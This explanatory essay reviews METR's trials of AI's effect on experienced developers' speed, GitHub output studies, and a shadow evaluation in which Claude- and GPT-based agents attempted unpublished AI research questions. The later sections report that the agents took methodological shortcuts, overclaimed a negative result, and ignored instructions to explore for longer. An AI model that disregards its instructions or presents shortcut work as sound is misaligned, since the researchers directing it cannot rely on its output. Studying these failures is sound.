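Researchers outside the AI companies can run their own experiments on what AI does now. In the first half of 2025, METR timed experienced programmers as they did some of their work with AI and some without it. In 2026, a group centred on Princeton University gave AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) research questions that human researchers had just answered, and asked those researchers to mark the agents' results. Both teams collected forecasts beforehand, so the studies also tested people's judgement of AI.

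### How the trial worked

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the project had more than a million lines of code. One of them, Domenic, works on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. METR, which ran the trial, paid the developers $150 an hour.

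The trial had four steps:

1. Each developer listed real tasks in their own project, such as fixing a fault or adding a feature, and split up anything longer than about two hours.
2. For each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and how long without.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.
4. The developer did the work, usually with the screen recording, and reported the time spent, including any corrections after another contributor had reviewed the change.

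On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool or none. They mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden.

Listing the tasks before the coin flip prevents AI from changing how the work is divided and counted. Some earlier studies counted lines of code or completed changes, and AI can raise both without getting more done, because it writes longer code and makes it easy to split a job into pieces. Others used artificial exercises. In one, developers with AI wrote a simple web server 56% faster, but most programmers spend their time on other kinds of work.

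Tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer on average. Part of that gap was bad luck, since the coin had given AI slightly harder tasks. Developers had expected the AI-allowed tasks to take 116 minutes without AI and the others to take 106. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

log *T* = α + β·*A* + δ·log *F* + ε

Here *T* is the time a task took, *A* is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 if it didn't, *F* is the developer's own forecast of the time without AI, and ε is everything else. The effect of AI on the time is e^β − 1, estimated at +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The table applies each estimate to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

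| Estimate | Effect of AI on time | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economists, beforehand | −39% | 61 |
| 54 machine-learning experts, beforehand | −38% | 62 |
| The developers, before each task | −24% | 76 |
| The developers, after the study | −20% | 80 |
| Measured | +19% | 119 |

### What the forecasts added

The experts' forecasts make it hard to claim that the slowdown was obvious. METR had given the experts a detailed description of the study, including the projects and the developers' experience with AI, so they already knew most of the facts that later seemed to explain the slowdown. They still expected AI to save more than a third of the time. If METR had published only the last row, many readers would have found it obvious that AI doesn't help people who have known a huge codebase for five years.

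They also had a little money at stake. METR offered most of them $50 × (1 − error²), with a minimum of zero. The error was the gap between the guessed and true ratio of time without AI to time with it. Someone who predicted a 39% time saving guessed a ratio of about 1.64. The true ratio was about 0.84, so that forecast would have earned about $18. Predicting no effect would have earned almost $49.

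Unlike forecasts of AGI, these forecasts were about a precise question and could be checked within months. The experts were therefore wrong about AI or programming, not about the meaning of a word.

The developers badly misjudged AI's overall effect, but they were better at ranking tasks than the table suggests. They predicted quite well which tasks would take long, and they had some idea of where AI would help. On the third of tasks where they expected the largest savings, AI did not slow them down, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank.

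### Why the developers still misjudged it

After weeks or months of working both with and without AI, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. One reason is that they did each task only once, so a developer who saw AI write a function in seconds never saw how long it would have taken by hand.

The developers would not have learned much from comparing their own records either. Each did about 15 tasks, roughly half with AI. The forecast times varied so much from task to task that two averages of seven or eight tasks could easily differ by a third through chance, which would hide an effect of 19%. The effect appeared only in the pooled results of all 16 developers, and even there the confidence interval only just excludes zero.

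METR's staff also labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, in steps of about ten seconds, to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output, and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and one reported wasting at least an hour on an attempt he then threw away.

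Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. People may judge how long a job took partly by how tiring it was, which would explain the error in the developers' time estimates. But other developers noticed no difference in effort, so this is only a plausible guess.

The developers' mistake is a reason to be careful with surveys. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they produced thanks to AI. According to Clawdbytes (2026), the median answer was 1.4 to 2 times as much for March 2026 and, looking back, about 1.3 times for March 2025. Developers in the trial did many of their tasks in March 2025, and AI was slowing them down. Both results can be true, because the survey covered different people and asked about value. Someone who uses AI to make a useful chart they would otherwise have skipped gains some value but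 saves no time. Still, the trial shows that sincere people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. DeBoer's rule of believing what people can show him now needs a further condition, because these developers would happily have shown him how they thought AI sped them up.

### Objections to the trial

The sample was small and unusual, made up of experts on old, complicated projects with strict standards. AI slowed down about three quarters of them. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to most programmers, to new projects or to later models. Tsai (2025), in *Study on AI Coding Tools*, quotes METR's description of the trial as a "snapshot of early-2025 AI capabilities in one relevant setting". People who rely heavily on AI may also have been less willing to join a study that would take it away half the time.

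Critics also said the tools were dated. Platformer noted that such studies lag far behind AI development, and that these developers had mostly used models from the Claude 3.5 period. But Goedecke, in *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, praised the trial for using the best tools available at the time, when many studies still relied on older models. Both are right, because the tools were current when the developers used them but were becoming outdated by the time METR published the result in July.

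The trial leaves open whether the developers were slower because they lacked practice with AI. Only 44% had used Cursor before. Leaving out each developer's first few AI tasks, up to eight, made no clear difference to the slowdown, so lacking a few days' practice was not the cause. The evidence that longer practice helps is weak because it came from one developer, at first thought to be the only one with more than 50 hours on Cursor, who seemed to have been about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had started with more than 100 hours. AI had slowed that developer down, and including their tasks brought the average speedup for the experienced group to about zero.

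Developers may also have been slower with AI because they did more within each task. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work with AI, though the difference could be due to chance, and longer code is not always better. Those who reported expanding their tasks when they had AI were slowed down less than the others, which counts against this explanation.

Becker and colleagues checked 21 possible causes in this way and found evidence for five: the developers' over-optimism about AI, their familiarity with the code, the size of the projects, the AI's unreliability, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. For instance, AI slowed developers down more on tasks they already knew well. The coin flip supports the main result much more than it supports these explanations, because each explanation rests on comparing small groups of tasks. Becker and colleagues call this part of their analysis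 speculative.

### Why METR could not simply repeat it

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. For the original developers, AI now cut task time by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

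METR (2026) published these numbers in February 2026 with a warning that they were unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the keenest AI users stayed away. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

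Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time on four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves two hours out of ten, or 20%. If the developer leaves out three of the four tasks where AI helps, the trial covers seven tasks and measures a saving of half an hour, or about 7%.

Some developers also failed to finish the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long any one task took. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its new estimates are probably too low. But it calls the data "only very weak evidence" of how large the increase was. Bowley (2026) warned in *METR's developer productivity research* that people were already sharing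 the follow-up as proof of an 18% gain.

The refusals are a sign that developers value AI more than they used to. They cannot show how much time AI saves, because the developers in the first trial would also have said that AI was helping them.

METR listed other possible designs, each with a drawback. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from holding tasks back, but it would lose the realism of their own work. Assigning each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI would solve the same problem but make recruitment even harder. METR also analysed 5,305 records of past work by seven of its own staff, using a language model to guess how long each job would have taken without AI. METR (2026) reported time savings of 1.5 to 13 times, but the post's author called this a soft upper bound and believed the true gain was substantially lower.

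### Counting what developers produce

Economists can avoid the problem of developers being unwilling to volunteer by studying what they publish. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers, before and after adoption, and counted commits, the individual changes developers save. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with agents that work alongside the developer and 180% with agents that work alone.

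The gains shrink as the work gets closer to a finished product. MIT Sloan reports an overall effect of 50% more projects and 30% more releases. For agents that work alongside a developer, IT Brew reports 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project) and 20% more releases. On four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps and no rise in total usage.

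Demirer and colleagues explain this with bottlenecks, because people still have to decide what to build, check it and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so one is a poor substitute for the other. Suppose finished software depends equally on a part that AI speeds up, *a*, and a part that only people can do, *h*. With this elasticity, output is (½*a*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3). If *a* rises by 180% and *h* stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited increase in *a* could not raise output by more than 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but any weights would give a similar limit.

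*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) finds such a bottleneck in the records of a company with a "2x" mandate for AI, where AI came to write about 90% of pull requests. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Requests written by AI were as likely to be merged as others, but after the mandate they took about 22% longer from start to finish. So the company produced more code, partly by having people check less of it. The number of merged requests doesn't measure how many faults got through, and we would need to know that to judge whether this was wise.

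These output studies are more recent and far larger than METR's first trial, but they give weaker evidence about cause because developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI. A developer may start using an agent because a busy project is beginning, and even careful matching may not remove that effect. Commits are also the kind of measure that Becker and colleagues avoided. Releases are harder to inflate, and they rose much less than commits. Total app usage may understate AI's effect, since people have only so many hours to spend on apps, however many good ones developers write.

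If reviewing and deciding do limit output, that strengthens the objection to Kokotajlo's method, which uses how much AI speeds up programmers to estimate when the automated coder will arrive.

### Asking agents to do the research

The forecast in AI 2027 depends on AI systems that can do AI research, which is a different skill from programming. Researchers usually test this skill with tasks a computer can score, such as making a small model train faster, and agents have beaten experts on some of these. But a researcher also has to choose what to try, decide what would count as evidence, and notice when an idea has failed.

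Another method is to submit AI-written papers to scientific conferences without telling the reviewers. This test is noisy. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A company can also submit many papers and mention only the one that was accepted.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the main question from a research paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the findings, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

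They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS. The research question in one was whether a language model's personality can be broken down and controlled by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The task in the other was to build a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate, before anyone knows the correct answers. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and access to the web. The staff stepped in three times, to work around a software fault, to extend the deadline by a day, and to ask for a rewrite because the first versions were unreadable.

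The authors rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1.

Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand, without telling them the research questions.

| Question | Collaborators' answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Would the original authors accept a paper, at least weakly? | Median chance 30% | They rejected both |
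| Would an agent meet a moderate standard, such as impressing the reviewer? | Median chance 60% | A few minor findings interested the reviewers |
| Would it take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not? | 10 of 12 said yes | Yes |
| Would it get stuck on errors it could not fix? | 9 of 11 expected this | No, apart from one fault that staff repaired |
| Would it pick out results that looked good? | 7 of 11 expected this | No sign of it |
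| Would the paper have obvious formatting faults? | 7 of 11 expected this | Both broke the page limit |

As in METR's trial, comparing the forecasts with the result shows what was new. Most collaborators correctly doubted that the agents had the judgement for research, but they underestimated the agents' engineering ability and honesty.

### What the agents did well, and why they failed

The agents read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Their first ideas were close to the ones the human authors had started with. They began with more exciting claims and dropped them when the experiments contradicted them. The personality agent even found something that its reviewer thought significant. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general. The agent trained a model only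 on the style of such answers, and this did not make the model behave badly in general.

The agents gave up on good ideas too quickly and on little evidence. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. It then studied five hand-picked traits and measured them mainly by counting words from a list it associated with each. David Africa, one of the original authors, pointed out that training a model on cheerful text and then counting cheerful words is close to circular.

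The detector agent considered six approaches and abandoned all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no approach of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He agreed from his own experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, but the agent was wrong to conclude from this that nothing else would.

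Each agent could also consult an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. In fifteen rounds of revision, it never accepted a paper, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. None started over, although they had time and more than half their model budget left. A human researcher with a rejected draft and several free days might well have tried another idea.

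Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in case the model or the surrounding software had caused the earlier agent's problems. The new agent found a real data set to test on, whereas the earlier one had relied almost entirely on artificial data. But it also ran weak experiments, contributed nothing new, and spent its whole model budget in just over two days.

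### How much two rejections can support

Two cases are very weak evidence of how often agents succeed. Agents that could write an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row one time in four, and agents with a 78% success rate would do so about one time in 20. The rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol adds less evidence than a third case would, because it used the same question.

The title of *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post on AI as Normal Technology by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who also co-wrote the paper, is therefore too strong. The study supports the narrower claim that these agents, with this much time and money, failed on these two questions in much the same way.

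The reviewers were not neutral either. They knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa remarked, in a comment he said he would leave out of a real review, that the agent had missed the point of his paper. The original authors who reviewed the work are also co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence, and that this could have affected their choices. They released the reviews and most of the records so that others can check them. The scores were low enough that a modest bias would probably not have changed the verdict.

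The study is stronger on how the agents failed. Anyone who reads the logs can see the hour at which an agent dropped its best idea and what evidence it had, which a score alone could not show. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* gives the example of an agent that fails a benchmark task just because a website asks it to prove it is human. Only someone who reads the record will see that the agent could have done the task.

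Some of the co-authors think the agents failed because they lacked creativity, while others think they became locked into an early conclusion. Software that forces the agents to start afresh might fix much of the problem if they lock in too early, but not if they lack ideas. Instructions to explore for longer did not work in this study, but that is a weak test because the agents ignored them.

People who expect rapid progress can accept all of this and keep their forecast. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that AI research may speed up even if agents can't handle open-ended questions on their own, since much of the work may consist of improving a known metric. A company can also have its staff choose the ideas and give the engineering to agents, which did it very well in the tests. The study tested whether agents can replace researchers but did not measure how much agents can help them.

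### From a snapshot to a forecast

After METR's trial, the AI 2027 forecasters lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, whereas few of the bets in earlier sections changed anyone's mind. The trial measured a quantity that the forecasters' model used, at a date the model covered.

The same trial soon became outdated. By the time METR published its follow-up, the best estimate for the original developers had changed from a 19% slowdown to an 18% time saving. Quoting the first figure in 2026 as a fact about AI was the same mistake as quoting old lists of image generators' failures. The Kirgis study is becoming outdated too, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within a month of the study's publication.

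Extrapolating from the two trials gives a very uncertain forecast. Tasks that take 100 minutes without AI took the original developers 119 minutes with AI in the first trial and 82 in the second. If the time shrinks by the same proportion again, the next figure is about 57 minutes. But the second trial's confidence interval runs from 62 to 109 minutes, and the same calculation then gives anything from 32 minutes to 100, which would be no saving. This range leaves out the uncertainty in the first trial and the tasks that developers held back. It also assumes that the proportion stays the same, which neither trial can test. Extrapolating METR's time horizons requires a similar assumption, but uses many more data points.

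More measurements would help, and the shadow evaluation is the easier of the two designs to repeat. It needs researchers with an unpublished paper and a few days to write a review, but nobody has to work without AI. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run it on more papers with newer models. If they fix the questions and the marking scheme in advance, forecasters on both sides could predict how many papers the original authors will accept. Someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 should expect acceptances before then, and several more rounds of rejections would be a reason to expect one later.
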